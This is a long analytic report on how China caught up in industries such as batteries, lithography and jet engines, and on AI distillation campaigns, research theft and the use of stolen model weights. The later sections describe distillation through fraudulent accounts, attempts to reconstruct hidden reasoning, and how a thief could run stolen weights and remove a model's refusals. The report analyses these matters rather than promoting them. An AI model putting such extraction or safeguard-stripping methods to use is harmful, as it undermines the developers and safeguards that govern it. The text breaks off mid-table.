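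The government then created a protected market. It subsidised electric cars and buses, and from about 2015 to 2019 it effectively limited the subsidies to vehicles with batteries from a list of approved manufacturers that excluded LG and Samsung. The think tank CSIS estimated total support for Chinese electric vehicles at about $231 billion from 2009 to 2023. Chinese battery makers also used lithium iron phosphate, a cheaper battery chemistry developed at an American university. The patent holders agreed not to charge them for batteries sold in China.

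According to SNE Research, CATL supplied about 38% of the world's electric-vehicle batteries in 2024 and BYD about 17%. Technology now also flows out of China. Ford licensed CATL's technology for a factory in Michigan, and in July 2025 China restricted the export of some battery manufacturing methods. South Korean police have investigated suspected leaks of battery secrets to a smaller Chinese company, SVOLT, but by then China already led the industry.

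### Chip-making machines

China's slowest progress has been in lithography, which uses light to print circuits on silicon. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Each machine produces this light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second. Because glass absorbs the light, the machine has to direct it with mirrors in a vacuum.

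Even a nearly perfect copy of the mirrors may be useless. Each mirror reflects about 70% of the light, so if the light hits 11 mirrors, about 2% reaches the silicon (0.7^11 ≈ 0.02). If an imitator's mirrors reflect 65%, only 0.9% gets through, and the machine prints less than half as many chips in the same time. The German company Zeiss, which makes ASML's mirrors, spent decades learning to polish and coat them, so a thief who took ASML's files would still lack Zeiss's skills.

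Insiders have taken some of ASML's secrets. In 2018 a California jury found that Xtal, a company founded by former ASML employees, had stolen source code for software that helps chipmakers prepare their designs for printing. A court later awarded ASML $845 million. In 2023 ASML said that a former employee in China had taken data about its technology. Neither case seems to have involved a complete machine design.

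China can't buy EUV machines because the Dutch government has never allowed their export to China. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was testing a Chinese machine of an older type, similar to one that ASML introduced in 2008. Three months later, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had built an EUV prototype, partly with components from old ASML machines. The prototype could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Companies elsewhere began selling chips made with EUV in about 2019, so success in 2030 would leave China about 11 years behind.

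Many analysts had expected China to need much longer to build the prototype. If the report is right, hired engineers and second-hand parts helped China more than any known theft of files. But ASML had EUV prototypes in the 2000s and still needed more than a decade to make the machines reliable enough for factories.

### Made in China 2025

Beijing's Made in China 2025 plan covered all of these industries, and recent assessments broadly agree on where it succeeded. Bloomberg Economics looked at 13 key technologies in 2024 and judged that China led in five, including high-speed rail and electric vehicles with their batteries, and was catching up quickly in seven others. In April 2025 the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China also listed rail and electric vehicles as successes, along with shipbuilding, but thought China had fallen short in aerospace. The chamber's members compete with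 Chinese companies and have reasons to emphasise the threat, but that makes its finding of a shortfall in aerospace more credible.

The Chamber also pointed out that growth in China's manufacturing output slowed from 7% in 2015 to 6.1% in 2024, although the plan had called for it to speed up. A 2025 Rhodium Group report for the US Chamber of Commerce similarly found large gains in market share and self-reliance, alongside continued dependence on some foreign technology. Market share is an imperfect measure of a technology gap, because a government can raise it by telling state companies to buy local products, even if those products are worse.

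| Industry | Known theft | Main legal channels | Position in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind turbines | Insider took control software | German licences, acquisitions, home market | Leads in volume, mostly at home |
| Memory chips | Insiders took Micron and Samsung secrets | Qimonda's files, foreign machines, state funding | About three years behind |
| Airliner engines | Intrusions with help from insiders | Purchase of finished engines, parts work, state funding | No certified engine for the C919 |
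| High-speed rail | None known on a large scale | Licences with training, state orders | Leads |
| Vehicle batteries | None known before China led | Licences, subsidies, protected market | Leads |
| Advanced lithography | Insiders took software and other data | Older machines, hired engineers, state funding | A decade or more behind |

China's progress in solar panels and nuclear reactors likewise came much more through legal channels than through the known intrusions. Its fighter engines took many years to develop despite the intrusions.

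### What separates fast catch-up from slow?

Theft doesn't predict which industries caught up. China leads in both of the industries in the table that had no known large theft, and two of the four that had one are where it is furthest behind. This doesn't show that theft is useless, because spies have most reason to steal what their country can't buy, and companies refuse to sell the technology that is hardest to replace. Without spying, China would probably still be behind in jet engines and lithography, and it might be further behind than it is now.

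The size of the home market can't be the whole explanation either. COMAC has more than 1,000 outstanding orders for the C919, according to *Китай заключил рекордные контракты на поставку двигателей GE*, yet it can't deliver the aircraft. A large market helps most when a company can start selling early and improve the product while selling it. In many industries, the cost of a unit falls by roughly 20% each time total production doubles. At that rate, a battery maker that goes from a thousand cells to a million would double its total production about ten times and cut its unit cost by 89%, while an engine maker that goes from 30 engines to 300 would double its total just over three times and cut its unit cost by about half.

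Chinese battery and train makers could also sell products that were not yet as good as the best. An early electric bus with a short range could still serve a short route. After a crash near Wenzhou killed 40 people in 2011, the railways cut the top speed from 350 to 300 km/h and didn't return to 350 until 2017. An airline can't accept an engine that is a little less safe, and a chipmaker loses money on a machine that often stops. Makers of jet engines and chipmaking machines therefore have to solve most technical problems before their first sale, which delays the experience they need to solve them.

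Hired engineers helped both in industries where China caught up quickly and in those where it caught up slowly. They seem to have been most useful when their new employers could also buy the right machines. A former Samsung engineer at CXMT could use much the same foreign equipment as in South Korea, while a former ASML engineer in Shenzhen had to help recreate parts that nobody would sell to China. This may explain why China is about three years behind in memory chips but more than a decade behind in the machines that print the most advanced chips.

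Whether China caught up in an industry probably depended on both the nature of the product and the willingness of foreign companies to sell production knowledge. High-speed trains are also complicated and have strict safety requirements, but China learned to build them within a few years because Siemens, Kawasaki and others taught its factories how. CFM sold COMAC finished engines but not the knowledge needed to make them. Six industries are too few to separate these causes reliably, especially since foreign companies tend to guard the most difficult products most closely.

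### Insiders and intrusions

Insiders committed most of the thefts in these industries. Karabasevic was an AMSC employee, engineers who changed jobs took the Micron files with them, and the alleged Samsung leaks came from Samsung's own staff. Among the industries in the table, hackers played the main role only in airliner engines, and even there insiders helped. *Building China's Comac C919 airplane involved a lot of hacking, report says* describes insiders as a fallback for the rare cases when the hackers couldn't get into a company's network. The malware those insiders planted, called Sakula, came from Yu Pingan, whom US prosecutors also connected to the OPM breach.

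Insiders know which files matter and can explain them afterwards, an advantage that better hacking can't remove. A case described by ITIF suggests that buyers of stolen secrets understand this. In the early 1990s DuPont offered to license its process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment, for $75 million, and China declined. A state-owned company, Pangang, later signed contracts worth $24 million with Walter Liew, a consultant who had hired former DuPont employees and used DuPont's secrets. When Pangang negotiated with another consultant, it wanted his firm to have former DuPont employees as well as DuPont's blueprints.

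GE also lost turbine secrets to an insider. Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer who worked on turbine seals, had set up a company in Nanjing that supplied parts for aircraft engines. A jury convicted him in 2022 of conspiring to steal GE's secrets, and he received 24 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former GE Power Engineer Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Economic Espionage*. Any stolen GE technology in the CJ-1000A could therefore have come from an employee instead of a hacker.

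These cases cast more doubt on the role of hacking than on the role of theft in general. Sinovel's software had the clearest path from theft to product, followed by CXMT's alleged process notes, and both came from insiders. The longest hacking campaign in the comparison targeted an industry in which China still has no competitive product.

However, insiders are probably overrepresented in the cases that reach court. Police can arrest an engineer in Seoul or inspect a turbine in Massachusetts, but they can't search a Chinese engine factory for copied files or question hackers who stay in China. A CSIS survey that included cases that never went to trial found 224 reported instances of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000, 46% of which involved hacking. But the survey counted every incident equally, so the theft of a notebook with 600 working process steps would count the same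 as an intrusion that yielded nothing useful.

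## What have distillation and stolen research done for Chinese AI so far?

The former Samsung researcher accused of taking 600 chip-making steps to CXMT fit them on 12 notebook pages, and AI research secrets can be even shorter. But the best-documented copying in AI is distillation, in which Chinese companies train their own models on answers from American ones.

### How distillation works

Developers build a language model in two stages. Pretraining on trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) gives it general knowledge and requires enormous computing power. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, reason and carry out particular tasks. Distillation mostly helps with post-training. The developer sends questions to a stronger model (the teacher), keeps the good answers and trains its own model (the student) to reproduce them.

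During training, software adjusts the student's weights to reduce a number called the loss:

loss = −[ln p(y₁) + ln p(y₂) + … + ln p(y_T)]

Here y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the teacher's answer. Each p is the probability that the student assigned to one of those tokens, given the question and the earlier tokens. The loss would be zero if every probability were 1, and it rises as the probabilities fall.

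Written reasoning gives a student model more to learn from than a bare answer does. If the student sees only that the answer to a maths problem is 204, it has a token or two to learn from and can memorise the number without learning the method. If the teacher also writes out 2,000 tokens of working, the student can learn from every step, including how to check a result and recover from a mistake.

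A small amount of such text can improve a model a lot. In early 2025, a team led by Stanford researchers trained an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters (weights) on 1,000 questions with reasoning from a Google model. Before this training, it solved 8 of 30 problems from a hard American maths competition. Afterwards, it solved 15. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried two ways of improving an Alibaba model of the same size. The model scored 47% on the same competition after practising by trial and error, and 73% after training instead on written solutions from R1, DeepSeek's own reasoning model. The Alibaba models had probably learned the necessary maths in pretraining and mainly had to learn how to use it.

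A teacher model can also grade the student model's answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes the approaches that earned high grades more likely. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, accused DeepSeek of using Claude to grade answers against set criteria. A student trained this way could in principle overtake its teacher at some tasks, because recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one.

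### What the copier doesn't get

Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that distillation can speed up or replace some phases of development but cannot steal a whole model. The copier doesn't receive the original model's weights, and still needs a pretrained model, chips and engineers who can tell which answers are worth keeping.

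It also gets only part of what the teacher computes. In the distillation that Google researchers described in 2015, the student could learn from the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible answer. If a teacher labels a photograph 70% wolf, 29% husky and 1% cat, the student can learn from those numbers that wolves look like huskies. A customer who receives only the word "wolf" learns much less. Providers of reasoning models also often show only a summary of the reasoning. Anthropic said that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

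Some Chinese researchers have written about the drawbacks of distillation. In November 2024, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turning them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and using these to improve a 72-billion-parameter Alibaba model. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, reports that the team also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. The worry has some precedent, since East German industries that received more stolen files later applied for fewer patents.

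### Breaking a contract or breaking the law

Distillation is legal in itself, unlike breaking into a company's computers, which is a crime in the United States whatever the intruder takes. Developers everywhere use distillation, and Google makes its cheaper Flash models by distilling larger ones. The American companies object that their terms of service forbid customers to build competing models from the outputs without permission, so their basic complaint is breach of contract.

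Theft of trade secrets would be a more serious charge. Toner thinks it could apply to the extent that distillation lets a company recreate a competitor's training data. But American trade secret law permits reverse engineering, and a distiller could argue that questioning a publicly sold product is reverse engineering. The provider would reply that the customer had lied to get an account. Copyright doesn't help the provider much either, because the US Copyright Office won't register text that a machine wrote without a human author. The American companies are also in an awkward position to complain, since artists, authors and media organisations are suing AI companies for training models on their work without permission, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* points out.

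The biggest practical difference between distillation and an intrusion is that the provider can see what it is giving away. Mandiant often couldn't tell how much data APT1 had taken, but an AI company can count and read the exchanges with its model, and it can close the accounts. Unlike a thief who keeps a stolen blueprint for good, a distiller has to get access again whenever there is a better model to copy.

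### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed nearly four fifths of the exchanges to MiniMax, whose campaign it caught before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours. The quick switch shows that MiniMax was eager for the newest model's answers, but it doesn't show how much they improved MiniMax's own model.

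OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that month. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Lawfare reported that Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

The White House then accused China of industrial-scale distillation in a memo of 23 April. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in the memo that such campaigns "systematically extract capabilities from American AI models", quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*. He also said they let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

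On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) named six companies in a joint advisory: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement—of their AI development strategy". According to CyberScoop, they said Beijing tacitly encourages the practice but does not direct it. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

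Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) came out two days later, with much larger numbers. The table combines the February figures with those in Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) and The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
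|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Accused of reselling access to Claude |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million from May to July |

Adding all of Anthropic's claims together would count some exchanges twice. In June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Anthropic accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, and the September figure covers part of the same period. Anthropic also says Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded customers' questions to Claude and passed off the replies as their own, so one exchange could both serve a customer and supply training data.

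The number of exchanges is a poor measure of their value. Alibaba's alleged total is about 14,000 times the number of examples the Shanghai researchers used, but nobody would expect 14,000 times the benefit. As with the Stasi's files, a small share of the material may account for most of the gain. Even so, the collection was probably a bargain. If each of Alibaba's exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, all of them would cost about $7.6 million at $50 per million tokens, the price Exame gives for Anthropic's advanced Fable model. Most Claude models are cheaper.

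Outsiders can't check the attributions. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported export controls on chips. But its claims broadly agree with those of its American rivals and three government agencies, and Chinese papers openly describe smaller projects of the same kind. Chinese developers therefore almost certainly distil American models.

It's harder to say which models benefited. The advisory lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, among the teachers for DeepSeek's R1 and another DeepSeek model. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, six months after R1, so it can't have helped to train the original R1. Moonshot allegedly used 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out about a year after K2, so it could only have contributed to K3 or a later version of K2.

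### China's reply and Washington's response

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. Chinese officials were more measured in private when US Commerce Department officials complained at meetings in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments, The Straits Times reports. Chinese developers have since asked the industry ministry what separates ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection.

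Chinese policy promotes distillation, mainly to put small, cheap models into factories. Eight government agencies included it in a manufacturing plan in January 2026. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, government documents and other records and found no government instruction to distil American models.

The US government has threatened sanctions over distillation but has mostly acted on chips. In June, a government panel approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, which restricts what a company can buy from American suppliers. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned in July that companies could be listed for distillation that amounted to theft. By mid-October, no Chinese developer of open-weight models, which anyone can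 download, had been listed, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026).

In November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to chips outside China. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give them more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). The department also blacklisted Apex, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba (The Business Times, *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*), citing a risk that Apex would divert chips. Alibaba replied that Apex had never done so, and the department gave no details of any violation (Global Times, *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*).

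### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In December 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute put the gap between open-weight and closed models at 4 to 8 months. That comparison is slightly different but still relevant, because most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Both gaps are far smaller than China's gaps in airliner engines and lithography.

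These figures may make Chinese developers look closer to American ones than they are. Researchers measure the gap with standard tests, and a model trained on another model's answers to similar questions may do better on those tests than on unfamiliar work. American companies also use some models internally for months before they release them.

We would expect distillation to produce a short lag, since a copier can't start until the teacher model is available. If a developer needed one month to collect answers, two to train and one to test, it would release its model four months after the teacher. But a developer that read published research and knew from a rival's product what was possible would also follow after a delay. R1 came out about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, and we can't tell from the dates alone how DeepSeek managed it so quickly.

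### Does distillation explain China's progress?

The strongest claim comes from an American official, who told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic made a weaker claim that both sides could perhaps accept, writing that the three companies' advances depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

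Toner testified in April that distillation was unlikely to be the only factor, or even the main one, though she said public information couldn't show how important it was. Anthropic later published much larger figures for the summer. Those figures are a reason to take distillation more seriously in models from the second half of 2026, but they can't change the explanation for earlier ones.

Chinese papers contain plenty of work that the outputs of American models could not have supplied. In May 2024, several months before the distillation that the advisory describes, DeepSeek published a method that cut the memory its model needed for tracking a conversation by 93% compared with an earlier DeepSeek model. DeepSeek also described an early version of R1 that learned to reason by having its answers marked automatically, with no worked examples to imitate. Its score on the maths competition rose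 from about 16% to over 70%. DeepSeek told reviewers at the journal *Nature* that R1 hadn't copied reasoning from OpenAI's models, though it said web pages in the pretraining data could contain AI-written text. American agencies dispute the claim about copying, but other researchers have since used R1's published training method successfully, so the method works.

Open publication also brings ideas into China. In 2024 the American programmer Keller Jordan and others published Muon, a new way of adjusting a model's weights during training. Moonshot adapted it for large models, reported that training with it took about half the usual computing power, and published the details. This was a large gain from foreign research, and it involved no theft or distillation. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) notes that Moonshot also credits the improvements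 in Kimi K3 to the model's architecture. Moonshot has been accused of distillation, however, so it would be expected to say this.

Distillation may matter more for the many smaller models that Chinese firms use in practice. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan described using OpenAI's GPT-4o to help train a small model to organise programming work. GPT-4o was then almost two years old. An older model is evidently good enough to help train small models for modest tasks, so cutting off access to the newest American models would do little to stop this kind of distillation.

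### What happened when access got harder

The delay of Z.AI's GLM-5.5 model is a rough test of how much a leading developer depends on distillation. Z.AI had planned to release the model in November 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites one person familiar with the matter who said the delay was partly due to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.AI then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new limits on computing could push the release into early 2027 or later.

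This is better evidence than the fall in hacking after 2014, because AI developers release models so often that losing an input should affect their releases within months. It suggests that Z.AI relied on American outputs for part of its work but could cope without them, since the first delay was apparently about a month and distillation explains only part of it. On 23 November Z.AI released another model, GLM-5.4, which it says matches models several times larger. But the evidence about delays is one anonymous account of one company's schedule.

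Losing computing power seems to be worse than losing distillation. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to data centres abroad. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation would have an effect sooner, because they affect the post-training of intermediate releases. Limits on computing would affect the pretraining of flagship models. He expected the gap with the leading American models to widen in the near term.

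We can't neatly separate the contributions of distillation and computing power, because a developer needs both. Anthropic argues that distilling at scale itself requires advanced chips. Without distillation, Chinese developers would probably have needed some weeks or months more of post-training per model.

### Linwei Ding's files

The theft of AI research has left much less evidence. The best-known case is Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google who copied thousands of pages of confidential files in 2022 and 2023. The files described Google's specialised AI chips, the systems built around them and the software that links thousands of chips into one supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. According to prosecutors, he told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying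 Google's technology.

In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft (Justice Department, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). The government said he took 105 confidential documents (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*). His lawyers had argued that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret (Bloomberg Government, *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*, 2026).

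The judge later threw out the seven espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. The theft convictions stand, and The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that the government's role distinguished the two sets of charges. Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026).

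Nothing in the public record shows that anyone built a working system from the files, though "no actual loss" is a lawyer's claim. The files would have been hard to use. As Toner points out, stolen chip designs are of limited value without access to leading-edge factories, most of which are run by the Taiwanese company TSMC. The software was written for Google's own hardware, so engineers in Shanghai would have had to rewrite much of it for other chips. Ding understood part of the system because he had worked on it, but he was one member of a very large organisation.

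A capable team of Chinese engineers might still have learned from the files how Google kept a large cluster running when individual chips failed, or which designs it had chosen for connecting them. A company such as Huawei, which already makes AI chips and builds large systems with them, could have benefited more from this information than a start-up. There is no public evidence that Huawei or any similar company received it.

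### Secrets that fit in a sentence

Other AI research secrets are much easier to use than a chip design. Toner says they are often a few sentences, perhaps only one, that somebody could find in an internal document or chat. Researchers also often carry them in their heads to new employers.

Suppose a developer is considering 20 ideas for improving its training method. Each takes a month to test, and only one works. Finding it by testing them in random order would take 10.5 months on average. A stolen sentence that names the right idea would cut this to the one month needed to confirm that it works. A jet engine maker can't check a stolen recipe as quickly, because it has to make and test physical parts first.

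Leading Chinese developers also have most of what they need to use such a secret. They employ strong researchers, read the same papers as their American rivals and use much of the same software. They mainly lack computing power, so a secret that saves computing is especially valuable to them. With a method that halves the computing needed for training, a developer with 10,000 chips can train a model that would otherwise need 20,000.

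Some secrets are more complicated. A training recipe may involve hundreds of choices that work only in combination, and a trick that helps a small model may fail in a large one. The people who wrote the recipe also have tacit knowledge about what to do when a training run goes wrong. Even good secrets spread quickly because companies publish papers and researchers change jobs, so a thief may get an idea only months before it becomes common knowledge.

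Hackers have obtained material of this kind. In 2023, one got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. OpenAI reportedly believed that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. In the spring of 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to leading American developers. Toner thinks much of it could probably be used to train advanced models. Training on such data would take a developer far less effort than understanding a chip design. However, no public evidence shows that the data reached a Chinese company or that any Chinese model was built with stolen research.

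## Could a thief make full use of stolen model weights?

Someone who stole a model's weights could skip the training that distillation and stolen research secrets still require. We can see how much difference this makes by comparing a jet-engine blueprint with a weights file at each stage that Lindsay and Cheung describe: acquisition, absorption and application.

### A blueprint and a weights file

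The drawings, test records and coating instructions for a jet engine are spread across the maker's departments and suppliers, so a thief may learn what is missing only when a copied engine fails. A model's weights are one set of files, and a thief who had all of them and the right software could soon check that the model worked. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at 8 bits per parameter, well below the 6.5 terabytes that APT1 once took from a single organisation. But a partial theft would be less useful than it is with an engine, because a model with half its weights missing produces gibberish, while an engineer can still learn from half the drawings.

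The difference is greater at the absorption stage. The Xian factory took nearly three decades to certify its version of the Spey, partly because it lacked tacit knowledge. An AI developer's staff also have tacit knowledge, but the finished model already contains the results of their work, so whoever runs it benefits from their experience without having it. A computer in Shanghai can do the same calculations with the same numbers as one in San Francisco, so the copy should answer as well as the original.

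A manufacturer with a stolen engine blueprint still has to build a production line and make each engine. Model weights are already most of the product. A thief can copy them in minutes and then needs only software and chips to run them. But a stolen model goes out of date sooner than an engine design, since an engine can stay in service for decades while rivals overtake a frontier model within months.

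A 2023 leak gives some idea of how fast outsiders can put weights to use. Meta had offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them on an online forum. Within days, a programmer released software that ran the smallest model on a laptop. Meta had already published the models' design and some code for running them, which a thief might not get with a closed model. But many of the people experimenting with LLaMA were hobbyists, and a Chinese AI company has far more engineers and better equipment.

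Stolen weights are therefore more like the finished engines that COMAC buys for the C919 than like a blueprint. COMAC can power an airliner with those engines without knowing how to make them. But it still depends on CFM for new engines and spare parts, whereas a thief could keep copying the weights without the owner's help.

### What the file leaves out

The arrangement of the numbers in a weights file reveals much of the model's architecture, such as how many layers it has. But some settings may be stored elsewhere, and so may the tokeniser, which converts text into the units that the model processes. A laboratory that designs similar models could probably reconstruct missing settings, though this would take longer if the architecture were unusual.

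The thief also needs software that runs the model efficiently. Simple software might produce correct answers but waste most of the chips' capacity. Chinese developers are good at writing efficient software. DeepSeek reported that on one day in February 2025, its 671-billion-parameter model generated 168 billion tokens of answers on an average of about 1,800 Nvidia chips. Its engineers would have to adapt their software to a stolen model, especially if the owner had designed the model for Google's or Amazon's chips, but they wouldn't have to write it from scratch.

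An AI company's products also include software that isn't in the weights, such as the tools that let a coding model open files, run programs and search the web. Chinese companies sell similar products. A stolen model might work less well with unfamiliar tools at first, but the thief could retrain it to use them.

The most important things missing from stolen weights are those needed to build the next version: the training data, the training code and the records of failed experiments. A thief can't recover these from the weights.

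| Missing from the weights | What it is for | Does a capable Chinese laboratory have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Some settings and the tokeniser | Running the model at all | Could probably reconstruct them |
| Efficient inference software | Serving many users cheaply | Yes, but would have to adapt it |
| Tools and instructions | Coding, searching and other long tasks | Has similar ones |
| Training data | Training a successor from scratch | Has its own, perhaps of lower quality |
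| Training code and experimental records | Improving the training method | Has its own |
| Staff experience | Solving problems in the next training run | Yes, from its own models |

A Chinese laboratory thus has, or could build, what it needs to run the model, and has the skills to modify it. With the weights, it could train the model further on Chinese data, remove its refusals to answer certain questions, or use it to teach smaller models. Teaching smaller models this way would be better than ordinary distillation, because the laboratory would see the probability of every possible token, and the owner couldn't close the laboratory's accounts. But the laboratory couldn't repeat the original training run or learn why the owner had made each choice.

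### The arithmetic of running a copy

American companies don't publish the sizes of their best models, so Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025, will have to serve as a stand-in. It has about a trillion parameters. The number of chips needed to hold one copy is:

chips per copy = (parameters × bytes per parameter) ÷ (memory per chip × share of memory used for weights)

At 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, the weights fill 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. If the weights use 80% of it, one copy needs 1,000 ÷ (80 × 0.8) = 15.6 chips, rounded up to 16. Moonshot's instructions also specify at least 16 chips to run Kimi K2 at 8 bits with long conversations, even on Nvidia chips with more memory than the H100.

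The rest of the memory holds the conversations. Kimi K2 needs about 70 kilobytes for each token, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens needs 7 gigabytes. Sixteen H100s have 280 gigabytes left after loading the weights, enough for at most 40 such conversations at once, or many more short ones. Kimi K2 uses a memory-saving method that DeepSeek published in 2024, and a stolen model without a similar method could handle far fewer conversations at once.

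The best closed models may be several times larger than Kimi K2. The table shows how many H100s they would need, rounded up to whole servers of eight chips.

| Parameters | Size of weights at 8 bits | H100s per copy | Copies on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 1 terabyte | 16 | 625 |
| 2 trillion | 2 terabytes | 32 | 312 |
| 5 trillion | 5 terabytes | 80 | 125 |
| 10 trillion | 10 terabytes | 160 | 62 |

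A thief can reduce these requirements by storing each parameter in fewer bits, though this usually makes the model somewhat worse. Moonshot released a later version of Kimi K2 that stores most of its weights at 4 bits each, which cut the download to about 600 gigabytes.

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips that work together, according to Epoch AI. Separate copies of a finished model don't have to communicate, so they can run in different buildings or cities. Scattered chips are therefore much more useful for running a stolen model than for training a new one. One seller of smuggled chips told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. A company with 200 H100s could run 12 copies of a model the size of Kimi K2.

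### How many chips does China have?

Estimates usually convert different chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that could do as many calculations per second. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about 1 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks manufacturers had sold. This estimate excludes smuggled chips and foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent.

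Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the smuggled chips at 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's total, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure combines an estimate based on chips that left legitimate suppliers with one based on sales in China. Using two kinds of evidence makes the result more credible, but the two estimates may include some of the same chips.

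The evidence on diverted chips also depends heavily on two cases. Prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. Together they account for almost 90% of the computing power in the allegations that Epoch AI counted. Prosecutors haven't proved the Supermicro allegations in court, and Megaspeed's missing chips may not have gone to China. But trade records also point to large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

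H100-equivalents can be misleading because running a model depends on memory as well as calculation speed. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American export rules by limiting its calculation speed to about 15% of the H100's. But the H20 has more memory than the H100, so it can hold more of a model, and it reads that memory faster. Epoch AI counts China's H20 imports as 220,000 H100-equivalents, which is about 1.5 million chips. Until Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, the export rules therefore limited China's ability to train models much more than its ability to run them.

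The next table therefore uses numbers of chips and assumes that each copy of a trillion-parameter model needs 16. A copy would need more than 16 of some older chips because they have less memory.

| Source of chips | Estimated number | Copies if every chip ran the model |
|---|---|---|
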